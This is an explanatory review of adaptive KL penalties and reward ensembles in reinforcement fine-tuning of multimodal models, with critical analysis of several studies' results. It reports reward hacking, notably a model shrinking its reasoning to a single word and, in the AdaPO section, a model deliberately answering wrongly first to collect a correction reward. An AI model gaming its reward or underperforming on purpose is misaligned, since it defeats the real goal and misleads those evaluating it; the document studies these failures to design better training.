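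A different starting model, trained to give brief answers, developed a more extreme shortcut under GRPO. Its accuracy reward rose to 0.83, while its average reasoning shrank from 62.6 words to 1.75. In one response, the reasoning was just the word "sheep", and so was the answer. MAPO kept the reasoning at about 54 words. However, accuracy on MMAU, one of the four benchmarks, went from 76.5% to 75.9%, so longer reasoning was not enough to make the model better at using the recording.

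### Questions that require the image

Ye and colleagues kept standard GRPO but changed the training questions. They generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each plot had a second version, and in many pairs the same question had a different answer, so a model could not infer the answer from the wording alone.

On new plots with more points than any in training, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on gray images gave almost no gain. When each training prompt also included a written description of the image, the model still earned nearly the full reward but improved by only 12 points after 30 steps, compared with 32 without the descriptions. The penalty coefficient was 0.01 throughout, as in the geometry runs, so the difference came from what the model needed to do to earn the reward.

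Training on these plots alone lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. With a mixture of one-third plots and two-thirds ordinary questions, accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9%, and the model kept more than 80% of the gain on the new plots.

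## A penalty that grows with the reward: locating elements on a screen

In graphical user interface (GUI) visual grounding, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns the coordinates of a point to click. This is another task that a model can rarely do without the image, since an instruction such as "open the settings menu" does not include the button's location.

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used this task to study the parts of GRPO one at a time and introduced a KL penalty that grows with the reward. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on screenshots of websites and desktop software, sampling six responses per prompt. Most runs lasted 500 steps of four prompts each, or about 2,000 examples, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They compared runs by accuracy on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of instructions for phone, desktop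 and web screens. A response counts as correct if its point falls inside the element's true bounding box.

### From matching boxes to hitting the target

Kang and colleagues began with a common setup in which the model wrote its reasoning between one pair of tags and a bounding box between another. A response earned 1 point for matching this format exactly and 1 point if its box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. At test time, the centre of the predicted box served as the click. This plain reinforcement fine-tuning raised accuracy from 72.6% to 79.2%, but supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, reached 82.6% with the same training settings.

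Under the strict format rule, a response that omitted a single tag earned no format reward. The researchers replaced the rule with a soft format reward that gives partial credit:

- 1/2 for each of the two reasoning tags
- 1/3 for each of the two answer tags
- 1/3 for the right number of coordinates in the answer

The format reward is the total divided by 2, so it is at most 1. A response that lacks only its closing answer tag now earns 0.67 for format instead of 0. The new accuracy reward also accepts coordinates in any style. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 79.9%.

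Changing what the model predicts helped more. The IoU rule is stricter than the test. A predicted box centred on a button, but half as wide and half as tall, has an IoU of only 0.25, so it earns no accuracy reward even though the click would succeed. The rule never rewards a bad click, because if the centre of the predicted box lies outside the target, the target covers at most half of that box and the IoU cannot exceed 0.5.

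Using the IoU itself as the reward raised accuracy to 81.6%. The researchers then had the model predict a point instead of a box. Rewarding points within 80 pixels of the target's centre gave 82.7%, level with supervised fine-tuning, and rewarding any point inside the true box gave 83.4%. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025) later found in *GUI-Spotlight* that this all-or-nothing reward also did slightly better than one with a bonus for points near the centre.

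The in-box reward applies the benchmark's own rule to the training screenshots, so the proxy reward has little room to diverge from the goal of clicking correctly. However, it doesn't check the reasoning. In one published example, the model had to find a headline on a web page. The model wrote in its reasoning that the text might be "at the bottom of a section or in a list of articles", and then gave the right coordinates. Kang and colleagues present this as advanced reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't explain how the model arrived at those coordinates.

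### The Adversarial KL Factor

The runs described so far used a β of 0.04. Kang and colleagues then tried other values and a version of the penalty that varies by response. For response i, the new objective is

A_i − α_i · β · KL_i, where α_i = r_i / 2

Here r_i is the response's total reward, which is at most 2. The Adversarial KL Factor, α_i, is 1 for a correct click in the right format, 1/2 for a wrong click in the right format, and 0 for a response that earns no reward.

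The stated reason for increasing the penalty with the reward is that high-reward responses are the most likely to cause over-optimisation. The KL term can stay small even when the reward is high, if the original model already gives the response a high probability. A fixed β may then be too weak to counterbalance the reward. Several other methods do the reverse and relax the penalty for good outputs.

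Suppose all six responses in a group have the right format and two hit the target. The hits score 2 and the misses score 1. The mean is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each hit has an advantage of +1.41 and each miss has an advantage of −0.71. The penalty has a weight of β for the hits and β/2 for the misses.

With a fixed penalty at the same β, the weight would be β for all six. The factor therefore leaves the penalty on the hits unchanged and halves it on the misses, which lowers the average weight in this group to two-thirds of β. Because the factor never exceeds 1, it cannot supply the stronger restraint on high-reward outputs that was the reason for introducing it. An exploit that earned full marks would face exactly the same penalty as before. (The preprint's pseudo-code divides the format reward by 1.5, which would let the factor reach 1.17. The 2026 conference version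 of *GuirlVG* corrects the divisor to 2.)

The factor does change what happens to wrong answers. Training makes their tokens less likely, and with GRPO's usual estimator the penalty pushes those tokens back up towards their probability under the reference model. The factor halves that push. If the factor helps, a likely reason is that the model can move away from wrong answers more easily, which is quite different from the reason Kang and colleagues give.

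The size of the effect also depends on the format reward, an arbitrary feature of the scoring. When every response in a group has the right format, this reward adds 1 to every score. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the added 1 doesn't change the advantages, but it does change the factor. Without the format reward, a hit would score 1 out of 1 and a miss 0 out of 1, so the penalty on misses would disappear.

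### Results at each penalty strength

The table gives all five published settings, each after 500 steps with the soft format reward and the in-box reward. The weights for misses are for responses in the right format.

| β | Factor | Weight on hits | Weight on misses | ScreenSpot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | no | 0.04 | 0.04 | 83.4 |
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 84.7 |
| 0.0001 | no | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 85.6 |
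| 0.0001 | yes | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 87.4 |
| 0.000001 | yes | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 77.5 |

Removing the penalty gave better results than the default β of 0.04, so there is no sign here that the unpenalised model over-optimised the reward. The odds formula for the optimal policy gives little reason to expect large differences between these settings. Even at a β of 0.04, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of a hit by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the optimal policy in every row of the table would almost always hit the target on the training prompts. The penalty could still make a difference by changing the course of training or the model's performance on screens it did not train on.

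The main evidence for the factor is that adding it at a β of 0.0001 raised accuracy by 1.8 points. But the factor also weakens the penalty on average, and Kang and colleagues did not test a fixed β of the same average strength. If a share p of well-formatted responses are hits, the average weight is β(1 + p)/2, which lies between 0.00005 and 0.0001, so a fixed β of about 0.00008 would have been a natural control. Reversing the factor, so that misses get the full penalty and hits get half, would have tested more directly whether the link to reward matters.

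The penalty's average strength is not an especially convincing explanation either. The fixed settings on either side of this range, 0 and 0.0001, scored 84.7% and 85.6%. A fixed penalty between them would reach 87.4% only if accuracy peaked sharply in that narrow interval.

The last row is the hardest to explain. Kang and colleagues interpret it as showing that too small a β harms performance. But the model scored 84.7% with no penalty, and a penalty weight of at most one in a million makes the objective almost identical to the unpenalised one. The two runs should have reached similar accuracy, yet they differ by 7.2 points. Either something else differed between them, or training is so sensitive that a negligible change can alter the result by several points.

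### How much of the gain could be chance

Other small changes to the set-up affected accuracy more than the factor did. Increasing the group size from 6 to 8 lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%, although a larger group gives a better estimate of the average reward. Stating the screen resolution in the prompt during both training and testing lowered it to 83.7%. Kang and colleagues take the group-size result as a sign that reinforcement fine-tuning is sensitive to minor details. If so, the factor's gain of 1.8 points in one pair of runs is weak evidence that it helps. They report no repeated runs to show how much accuracy varies with the random seed.

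ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), so a difference of 1.8 points corresponds to about 23 of them. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of that size would typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance. This chance variation is probably smaller here because both models were given the same instructions, but variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty.

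Kang and colleagues also chose their settings by ScreenSpot accuracy and then reported the final model's accuracy on the same benchmark. The best score among several noisy runs tends to be partly luck. The study's other two benchmarks are a better check on the final model, but Kang and colleagues reported no comparison on them with and without the factor.

Kang and colleagues report accuracy after 500 steps for each setting but no reward curves, so readers cannot check for over-optimisation. They also say that the final model kept improving slightly until about step 1,300. The results do not show any over-optimisation, so the factor may have raised accuracy without preventing any.

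### Final results

The final model used the factor with a β of 0.0001. It received the screen resolution only at test time, which had raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.0%. Kang and colleagues also extended training to 5,200 examples. They compared the model mainly with OS-Atlas, a 7-billion-parameter model with supervised training on 13.58 million examples. ScreenSpot-v2 corrects errors in the original benchmark, and ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. The table also includes scores that *GUI-C²* (2026), a later study of the same task, reports for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL.

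| Benchmark | OS-Atlas | Untrained Qwen2.5-VL, as listed in *GUI-C²* | GuirlVG, 2,000 examples | GuirlVG, 5,200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 81.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 18.9 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 36.1 |

GuirlVG beat OS-Atlas by 7.7 points on ScreenSpot and 17.2 on ScreenSpot-Pro with a tiny fraction of the data, but much of this lead came from its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL was already 7.9 points ahead of OS-Atlas before GuirlVG's training, which added the other 9.3.

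The starting score on ScreenSpot is uncertain. Kang and colleagues measured 72.6% for the untrained model, while *GUI-C²* reports 84.7%. Differences in the prompt or the evaluation code are a likely cause. If 84.7% is closer to what the model could already do, the full recipe gained 4 points instead of 16, and the run without a penalty only returned the model to its starting level. In that case, some of the improvement in the β experiments may have come from learning the expected answer format.

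Kang and colleagues left out other models trained with reinforcement learning because differences in data and starting models would have confused the comparison. Some of these models did much better on ScreenSpot-Pro. Lei and colleagues list SE-GUI, another 7-billion-parameter model, at 47.2% after training on only 3,000 examples. By October 2026, the results collected in *MHVF* (2026) included a score of 87.9% for a system in which GPT-5.5 zooms in on the screenshot in stages.

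### Later tests of the penalty on screens

No independent test of the Adversarial KL Factor appears to exist. The closest to a follow-up is *GUI-Spotlight*, which cites GuirlVG and shares two of its authors. Its model crops the screenshot repeatedly to narrow down the target before giving a point. In that paper, Lei and colleagues compared several changes to GRPO in runs of 400 steps, including removing the KL penalty by setting β to 0 instead of their default of 0.01. They kept this change for their final model and did not use the factor.

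Training collapse was a more serious problem for Lei and colleagues. After about 300 steps with plain GRPO, the model increasingly broke the required format for cropping commands, and its accuracy gradually fell. This run apparently included the default penalty, which did not prevent the collapse. They stopped it by adding a loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct, well-formatted responses.

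A stronger case for a fixed penalty comes from agents that carry out whole tasks on phones and websites. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such agents one action at a time, with a reward based mainly on whether the action matched a human demonstration. Often several actions were valid, but only the demonstrated one earned the full reward. A model can therefore raise its score by copying the demonstrator's choices without getting better at the task.

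This reward led to over-optimisation. The training reward rose almost identically with and without a penalty, but without one, accuracy on held-out actions and success on complete tasks both got worse during training. A small penalty made both more stable. Accuracy on single actions also predicted success on complete tasks better with the penalty, with a correlation of 0.89 across saved versions of the models, compared with 0.63 without it.

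Yang and colleagues also tested four fixed values of β on a 3-billion-parameter model. AndroidWorld measures success on complete phone tasks, and AndroidControl measures accuracy on single actions. In the last column, an action counts as correct if any of four attempts is right.

| β | AndroidWorld (%) | AndroidControl, one attempt (%) | AndroidControl, four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 49.8 | 58.0 |
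| 0.001 | 25.2 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.01 | 21.7 | 51.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.05 | 20.0 | 49.8 | 66.1 |

A β of 0.001 was best in the first two columns. The AndroidWorld test had 115 tasks, so the lead over no penalty was only four tasks. The gain was clearer with four attempts, where every penalty tested raised the score by about 7 to 8 points. This fits the finding that the unpenalised model's outputs became less varied. On a benchmark of website actions, the model without a penalty did slightly better on a single attempt, scoring 43.8% compared with 42.7% at a β of 0.001.

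The difference between the rewards may explain why the penalty mattered more here than in GuirlVG. In GuirlVG, a point outside the true box is a wrong click, whereas here an action that differs from the demonstration may still be valid. The Adversarial KL Factor would work badly with this reward, because it would relax the penalty on valid actions that are scored as wrong. Yang and colleagues instead reduced the negative advantages, most strongly when few responses in the group matched the demonstration. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a difference of four tasks, though they warn that the method is sensitive to its settings.

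When Yang and colleagues added 20,000 examples of locating elements to the training of the 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.3% to 61.4%, but its accuracy at choosing the next action on a website fell from 49.1% to 43.9%. GuirlVG's benchmarks could not have detected such a drop.

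## Penalties that vary with advantage, difficulty or training stage

A fixed β applies the same penalty to every output throughout training. Several methods instead vary the penalty by output, prompt or training step. Most methods that vary it by output relax it for high-scoring outputs, but the Adversarial KL Factor, the method described earlier for locating elements on a screen, increases the penalty as the reward rises.

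### Holding the divergence at a target

An early adaptive penalty adjusted a single β shared by all outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained text-only models with PPO. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

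error = (KL − target) / target, held between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

One experiment used a target KL divergence of 8 nats. If the measured divergence is 10 nats, the relative error is 0.25, which is capped at 0.2, so a β of 0.1 rises to 0.102. At 7 nats, the relative error is −0.125 and β falls to about 0.099. Because β can grow by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

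This controller makes runs comparable, but it doesn't use the reward, so it responds the same way to an exploit and a real improvement that produce the same divergence. Developers must also choose the target divergence, and the best value depends on how good the reward model is.

*Pixelis* (2026), a vision-language method, uses a more elaborate controller to hold the KL per token near 0.15. The controller also uses the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error, so that β settles faster and overshoots less.

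### ADRPO: less penalty on above-average outputs

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, set the penalty separately for each output. Their method, ADRPO, minimises

reward loss + (β₀ − A) · divergence from the reference model

where A is the output's advantage and β₀ is a baseline strength. An above-average output therefore gets a weaker penalty and a below-average one gets a stronger penalty.

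For questions about audio, the researchers used the KL divergence, set β₀ to 0.04 and clipped the advantage to between −0.04 and 0.04. GRPO's advantages are usually much larger in magnitude than that, so in practice the penalty weight is almost always either 0, for above-average answers, or 0.08, for below-average ones.

Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.6% on 1,000 questions from the MMAU benchmark before training, 74.2% after training with GRPO at a fixed β of 0.04, and 76.0% after training with ADRPO. The gain over GRPO is 18 questions. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.9 points between separate test sets of this size, though probably less on shared questions.

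Changing the clipping range made little difference to accuracy. With a range of ±0.02, good answers kept a penalty of 0.02 and accuracy was 76.1%. With ±0.08, the weight on good answers became negative, so the objective rewarded the model for moving away from the reference model on those answers, and accuracy was 75.7%. There is therefore little sign that the improvement came from removing the penalty on good answers.

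Fan and colleagues also tested two small text-only models, one of which reached five times GRPO's reward. But they used the same reward model for training and final scoring, with no held-out measure, so a higher score could equally reflect better answers or more over-optimisation.

### The image version of ADRPO

For images, ADRPO replaces the KL divergence with a penalty based on the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. In practice, the penalty is the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the policy and the reference model. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty uses the same squared difference but multiplies it by a factor that depends on the denoising step.

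The adaptive weight has a useful mathematical effect here. Let v be the policy's velocity, v_ref the reference model's and u the velocity that leads to the sampled image. For one noisy image, the loss is

A · ‖v − u‖² + (β₀ − A) · ‖v − v_ref‖²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

v = v_ref + (A/β₀) · (u − v_ref)

The policy moves towards a good image and away from an equally bad one by the same amount. With a fixed weight of β₀, the fraction of the distance it moves would be A/(A + β₀) instead of A/β₀. At β₀ = 1, an advantage of 0.9 would then move the policy 47% of the way towards the image, but an advantage of −0.9 would push it away by nine times the distance. At an advantage of −1, the loss would have no minimum. A stronger penalty on poor images prevents both problems, whether or not high scores are trustworthy.

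The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 to raise its CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Their closest baseline, ORW-CFM-W2, uses a fixed Wasserstein penalty.

| Measure | Before training | Fixed penalty | ADRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score (reward) | 29.27 | 31.42 | 32.97 |
| Diversity | 5.08 | 3.86 | 5.13 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.53 | 5.29 | 6.27 |
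| ImageReward | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| PickScore | 20.81 | 20.97 | 22.78 |

The fixed-penalty model lost variety, and its aesthetic score fell slightly while its reward rose. ADRPO avoided both problems and had the highest reward. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive penalty, because the two methods also use different loss functions for the reward. ADRPO can push the model away from poor images, but the fixed-penalty method can't because it gives every image a non-negative weight.

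### OThink-MR1: a penalty that depends on the training step

In *OThink-MR1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), β varies over training but is the same for every output at a given step. The aim is to let the model explore early and keep it closer to the reference model later. The text describes a weight that starts small and grows, but the published formula first lowers it:

- **First 30% of training:** β falls steadily from the midpoint of its range to the minimum.
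- **Remaining 70%:** β rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum.

For geometry problems, β started at 0.01, fell to 0 and then rose to 0.02. For counting objects, its range was 0.04 to 0.1. The models were versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO, constant β | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, varying β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, geometry | 15.5% | 30.2% | 32.5% | 34.4% |
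| 2 billion, counting | 42.5% | 64.5% | 68.5% | 76.5% |
| 7 billion, geometry | 33.2% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| 7 billion, counting | 76.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |

The geometry comparison for the smaller model is unusually fair. Liu and colleagues tried six constant values of β from 0 to 0.05 and used the best, 0.01, as the baseline. The schedule's β averages 0.0085, so its 4.1-point gain (31 more correct answers on the 753 test problems) is unlikely to come from a difference in average strength. This is moderate evidence that the timing of the penalty matters, but each version was run only once, so the gain could be luck.

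The counting comparison is weaker. The constant β was 0.04, the lowest value in the schedule, while the schedule's average is about 0.066. The paper calls 0.04 optimal but reports a search only for geometry, so a constant of 0.066 might have done as well as the schedule.

With every training method, accuracy on counting rose and then fell as training continued. The researchers attributed this to overfitting and limited training to 100 or 120 examples. They don't report whether the reward was still rising, so it is unclear whether the decline was over-optimisation. They also tested each model on the task it had not been trained on, where training with the varying penalty did much better than supervised fine-tuning. That comparison shows a benefit of reinforcement learning over imitation, but it doesn't test whether a varying β is better than a constant one.

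### Asymmetric Policy Optimization: less penalty on hard questions

*View-R1* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first compares GRPO with and without a KL penalty on visual reasoning. Without the penalty, the model learned faster, but its accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, later declined. With the penalty, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising, and the model did better on general visual questions. The researchers attribute the decline to forgetting, which differs from reward exploitation because a model can forget other skills even when the reward is accurate.

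Their method, Asymmetric Policy Optimization (APO), relaxes the penalty on correct answers to hard questions. Difficulty, d, is the share of the group's answers that are wrong. The penalty weight is

β · (1 − e^(e·(d − 1))) for a correct answer

β for a wrong answer

where e is about 2.718. If one of eight answers is wrong, the correct ones keep 91% of the penalty. If half are wrong, they keep 74%, and if only one is correct, it keeps 29%. The method discards groups in which every answer is correct.

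APO also makes the advantage of a wrong answer more negative if the answer is longer than the average correct one. At the published setting, it multiplies the advantage by only 1.01 for a wrong answer 100 tokens longer than that average.

The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. MathVerse is another visual mathematics benchmark.

| Version | MathVista | MathVerse |
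|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO, fixed penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, difficulty-based penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |
| Full method | 66.2 | 41.6 |

On MathVista, the difficulty-based penalty beat the fixed one by 5.6 points and no penalty by 2.0 points. Most of the gain over the fixed penalty therefore came from weakening a penalty that was too strong for this task. The paper reports only one fixed β, so a smaller constant might have closed some of the remaining gap. Each result comes from a single training run.

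The formula for the weight mattered about as much as having an adaptive penalty. An earlier version of the work, *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), also tested a weight of β(1 − d), which falls linearly as difficulty rises. The best MathVista score with this weight was 63.5, slightly below the score without a penalty. A cubic formula reached 64.6.

On general tasks, the full method raised MMStar from 54.1 to 61.3 and MMMU from 47.6 to 48.9. GRPO raised MMStar to 57.9 but lowered MMMU to 46.8. This GRPO model has the same mathematics scores as the one trained without a penalty, so it is probably the same run. If so, the general-task table has no comparison with a fixed penalty, which would be the most relevant one. The full method also improved InternVL3-2B, a model from a different family, from 56.7 to 65.4 on MathVista and from 47.3 to 48.9 on MMMU.

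### REVA-PO: advantage, uncertainty and resets

In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to write chest X-ray reports. The reward was BLEU-4, which measures how many short sequences of words a generated report shares with the radiologist's. BLEU-4 is an imperfect proxy because writing "left" instead of "right" changes few word sequences but can put a disease in the wrong lung.

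The penalty depends on the advantage and on H, the reference model's average uncertainty about the next token of the report. H is rescaled within the group so that it runs from 0 to 1. The weight is

β_min + (β_base − β_min) · (1 − H) for an above-average report

β_base + (β_max − β_base) · H for a below-average report

When the reference model was most uncertain, a good report gets the weakest penalty and a bad report gets the strongest. Guo and colleagues interpret high uncertainty as a sign that the reference model was unlikely to produce the report, but H doesn't quite measure that. H can be high because many continuations are reasonable, and it can be low when the model confidently favours words that the report doesn't contain.

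REVA-PO also resets both the policy and the reference model at regular intervals to the checkpoint with the best validation score. After a reset, the divergence between them is zero, so the policy can move further from its original starting point. Resetting to the best checkpoint rather than the current policy keeps a recently learned exploit out of the new reference, provided the validation score can detect the exploit.

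The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays and reports. CheXpert F1 measures how well the generated report agrees with the radiologist's on which diseases are present. RadGraph F1 measures how well the two agree on findings and the relations between them.

| Version | BLEU-4 (reward) | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
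| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |
| Constant penalty | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| Adaptive penalty, no resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| Full method | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |

Without the penalty, training collapsed early and the reward fell towards zero, so the scores in that row presumably come from a version saved before the collapse. Even so, CheXpert F1 was lower than before reinforcement learning while BLEU-4 was higher, which may be a sign of mild over-optimisation. However, RadGraph F1, the other clinical measure, improved.

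Without resets, training collapsed at about 6,000 steps even with the adaptive penalty. The researchers attribute this to the KL term, which grew until it dominated the updates. If they are right, the penalty contributed to the kind of collapse that KL penalties are often used to prevent.

The full method beat the constant penalty on both clinical measures, so relaxing the penalty on reports with high BLEU-4 scores did no visible harm. The rise in CheXpert F1 from 0.484 to 0.506 is the better evidence, because the score used to select checkpoints included RadGraph F1, which is therefore not fully held out, but not CheXpert F1. However, the comparison covers only one constant β.

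### AdaPO: when the model gains by answering wrongly

The clearest case of an exploited reward among these studies comes from training a model to check its own work. In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, Wang, Guo and colleagues had a vision-language model answer a question, then told it the solution might contain an error and asked for a final answer. They wanted it to correct wrong answers and keep right ones.

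A fixed reward could not produce both accurate first answers and effective self-correction. When correcting a mistake earned more than answering correctly both times, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL learned to give wrong first answers so that it could correct them, and its first-answer accuracy fell sharply. This was over-optimisation rather than training collapse, because the model followed the reward at the expense of the real goal. When answering correctly both times earned more, the model became too cautious and barely learned to correct itself.

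AdaPO changes the rewards according to P, the share of first answers to a question that are wrong. In the published example, the threshold is 0.6, and the rewards for ending with a correct answer are

correcting a mistake: 1 + (P − 0.6)

being right twice: 1 − (P − 0.6)

At P = 0.5, being right twice earns 1.1 and correcting a mistake earns 0.9. At P = 0.8, being right twice earns 0.8 and correcting a mistake earns 1.2. These rewards remove the incentive to make mistakes on easy questions but keep it on hard ones. On hard questions, the incentive could even grow, because deliberate mistakes raise P and so increase the reward for correcting them.

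The KL penalty works against this. AdaPO has separate coefficients for the two answers:

β for the first answer = β_base + λ · max(correction reward − right-twice reward, 0)

β for the second answer = β_base + λ · max(right-twice reward − correction reward, 0)

The penalty on the first answer therefore grows when a deliberate mistake would earn more reward. This is sensible because it limits how much the reward gap can raise the odds of the exploit. In the odds formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap g multiplies those odds by exp(g/β), which grows without limit if β is fixed. With AdaPO's rule, the exponent is g/(β_base + λg), which is always below 1/λ. If λ were 1, for example, the reward gap could never multiply the odds by more than about 2.7. The calculation assumes that the model can always correct its mistakes, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards weakens the guarantee in practice.

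The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| AdaPO without the adaptive reward | 55.1 | 53.8 |
| AdaPO without the adaptive penalty | 56.2 | 58.6 |
| Full AdaPO | 57.6 | 60.2 |

Without the adaptive reward, corrections and repeated right answers earn the same, which also switches off the adaptive penalty. Adding the adaptive reward alone raised final accuracy by 4.8 points, and adding the adaptive penalty raised it by another 1.6. The adaptive penalty also raised first-answer accuracy by 1.4 points, which fits its purpose of discouraging deliberate mistakes. Wang and colleagues don't compare the adaptive penalty with a range of fixed penalties.

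### The rules applied to one group

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, all in the right format, and two are correct. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The table shows the penalty weight under each rule for a baseline β of 0.04.

| Rule | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Held back most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 0.04 | 0.04 | all equally |
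| Target KL, after one update at 25% above target | 0.0408 | 0.0408 | all equally |
| OThink-MR1, counting settings | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 | all equally, most at the end of training |
| ADRPO, audio settings | 0 | 0.08 | wrong answers |
| APO | 0.02 | 0.04 | wrong answers |
| REVA-PO | 0.04 or less | 0.04 or more | wrong answers with high uncertainty |
| AdaPO, if these are first answers | 0.04 + 0.3λ | 0.04 + 0.3λ | first answers, right or wrong |
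| Adversarial KL Factor | 0.04 | 0.02 | correct answers |

ADRPO, APO and REVA-PO assume that a high score signals quality. If a correct answer was rare under the reference model, the KL penalty slows learning where the model has most to gain. The Adversarial KL Factor assumes instead that a high score signals risk. AdaPO treats a score as risky only when the reward favours a known form of cheating. Another option is to treat a high score as risky when several reward models disagree about it.

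The difference matters most when the model first discovers an exploit. Suppose only one of the eight answers earns the reward, and it does so by fooling the scoring rule. ADRPO gives it no penalty and APO gives it 0.012, less than a third of the baseline. APO's formula relaxes the penalty in the same way whether the answer is an exploit or a rare insight. The penalty recovers only as the exploit becomes common in the group and the measured difficulty falls.

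A stronger penalty on wrong answers doesn't necessarily discourage them either. Once training has made a wrong answer less likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty pushes its probability back up, as in the GuirlVG experiments. ADRPO's doubled weight can therefore slow the model's move away from that answer.

At this β, the penalty also has little direct effect on correct answers. Its force on a correct answer that has become more likely is at most 0.04, compared with 1.73 from the reward, so removing it changes the net force by only about 2%. These differences could add up over many updates, but their small size makes it harder to attribute large gains from a single run to the rule.

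### What could separate the two assumptions

When the reward checks a final answer, as in the audio, geometry and View-R1 experiments, a high score usually means the answer is correct. Relaxing the penalty carries little risk there, so these experiments are weak evidence of what would happen with a flawed reward. CLIP score and BLEU-4 are better tests because a model can raise either without producing better output. In both cases, the method that relaxed the penalty on high scores also did better on held-out measures. The image comparison also changed the reward loss, so *REVA-PO* is the cleaner evidence that a high score can be a useful sign of quality even when the reward is imperfect.

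AdaPO offers the best evidence for tightening the penalty in response to the reward, because the researchers had already shown that the model would exploit a fixed penalty. But AdaPO's penalty depends on the difference between two rewards and applies equally to right and wrong first answers, so its success doesn't show that high-scoring outputs in general need a stronger penalty.

Some methods relax the KL penalty on good outputs and others tighten it, and both kinds have beaten a fixed β. Each direction may suit a different task, or the fixed β may have been a poor choice, so that almost any change would have helped. Of the adaptive methods covered here, only *OThink-MR1* reports a search over constant values of β for its baseline, but its schedule doesn't distinguish between good and bad outputs.

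A more decisive experiment would use a reward with a known flaw and compare three penalties with the same average strength: one that weakens at high scores, one that strengthens at high scores and one that stays constant. It would repeat each run with several seeds and track a held-out measure throughout training. None of these studies reports such a comparison, or even a run with its own rule reversed.

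## Training on several reward models at once

A reward ensemble is meant to reduce errors in the reward, whereas a KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves. If the reward models in the ensemble make different mistakes, an output that exploits one of them should score poorly on the others, and a suitable combination of the scores will not favour it.

### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rule is to average the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the average with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

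score = mean − λ · variance

The variance is taken across the members, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other versions subtract the standard deviation or use the median. (Disagreement can also decide which outputs receive a KL penalty.)

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt. Answer A exploits no flaw in the models, B exploits a flaw in one of them, and C exploits a flaw all five share.

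| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.94 |

The mean ranks B above A because one inflated score outweighs the other four, but every other rule ranks A above B. No rule ranks A above C, because the reward models give C similar scores, which leaves no disagreement to penalise.

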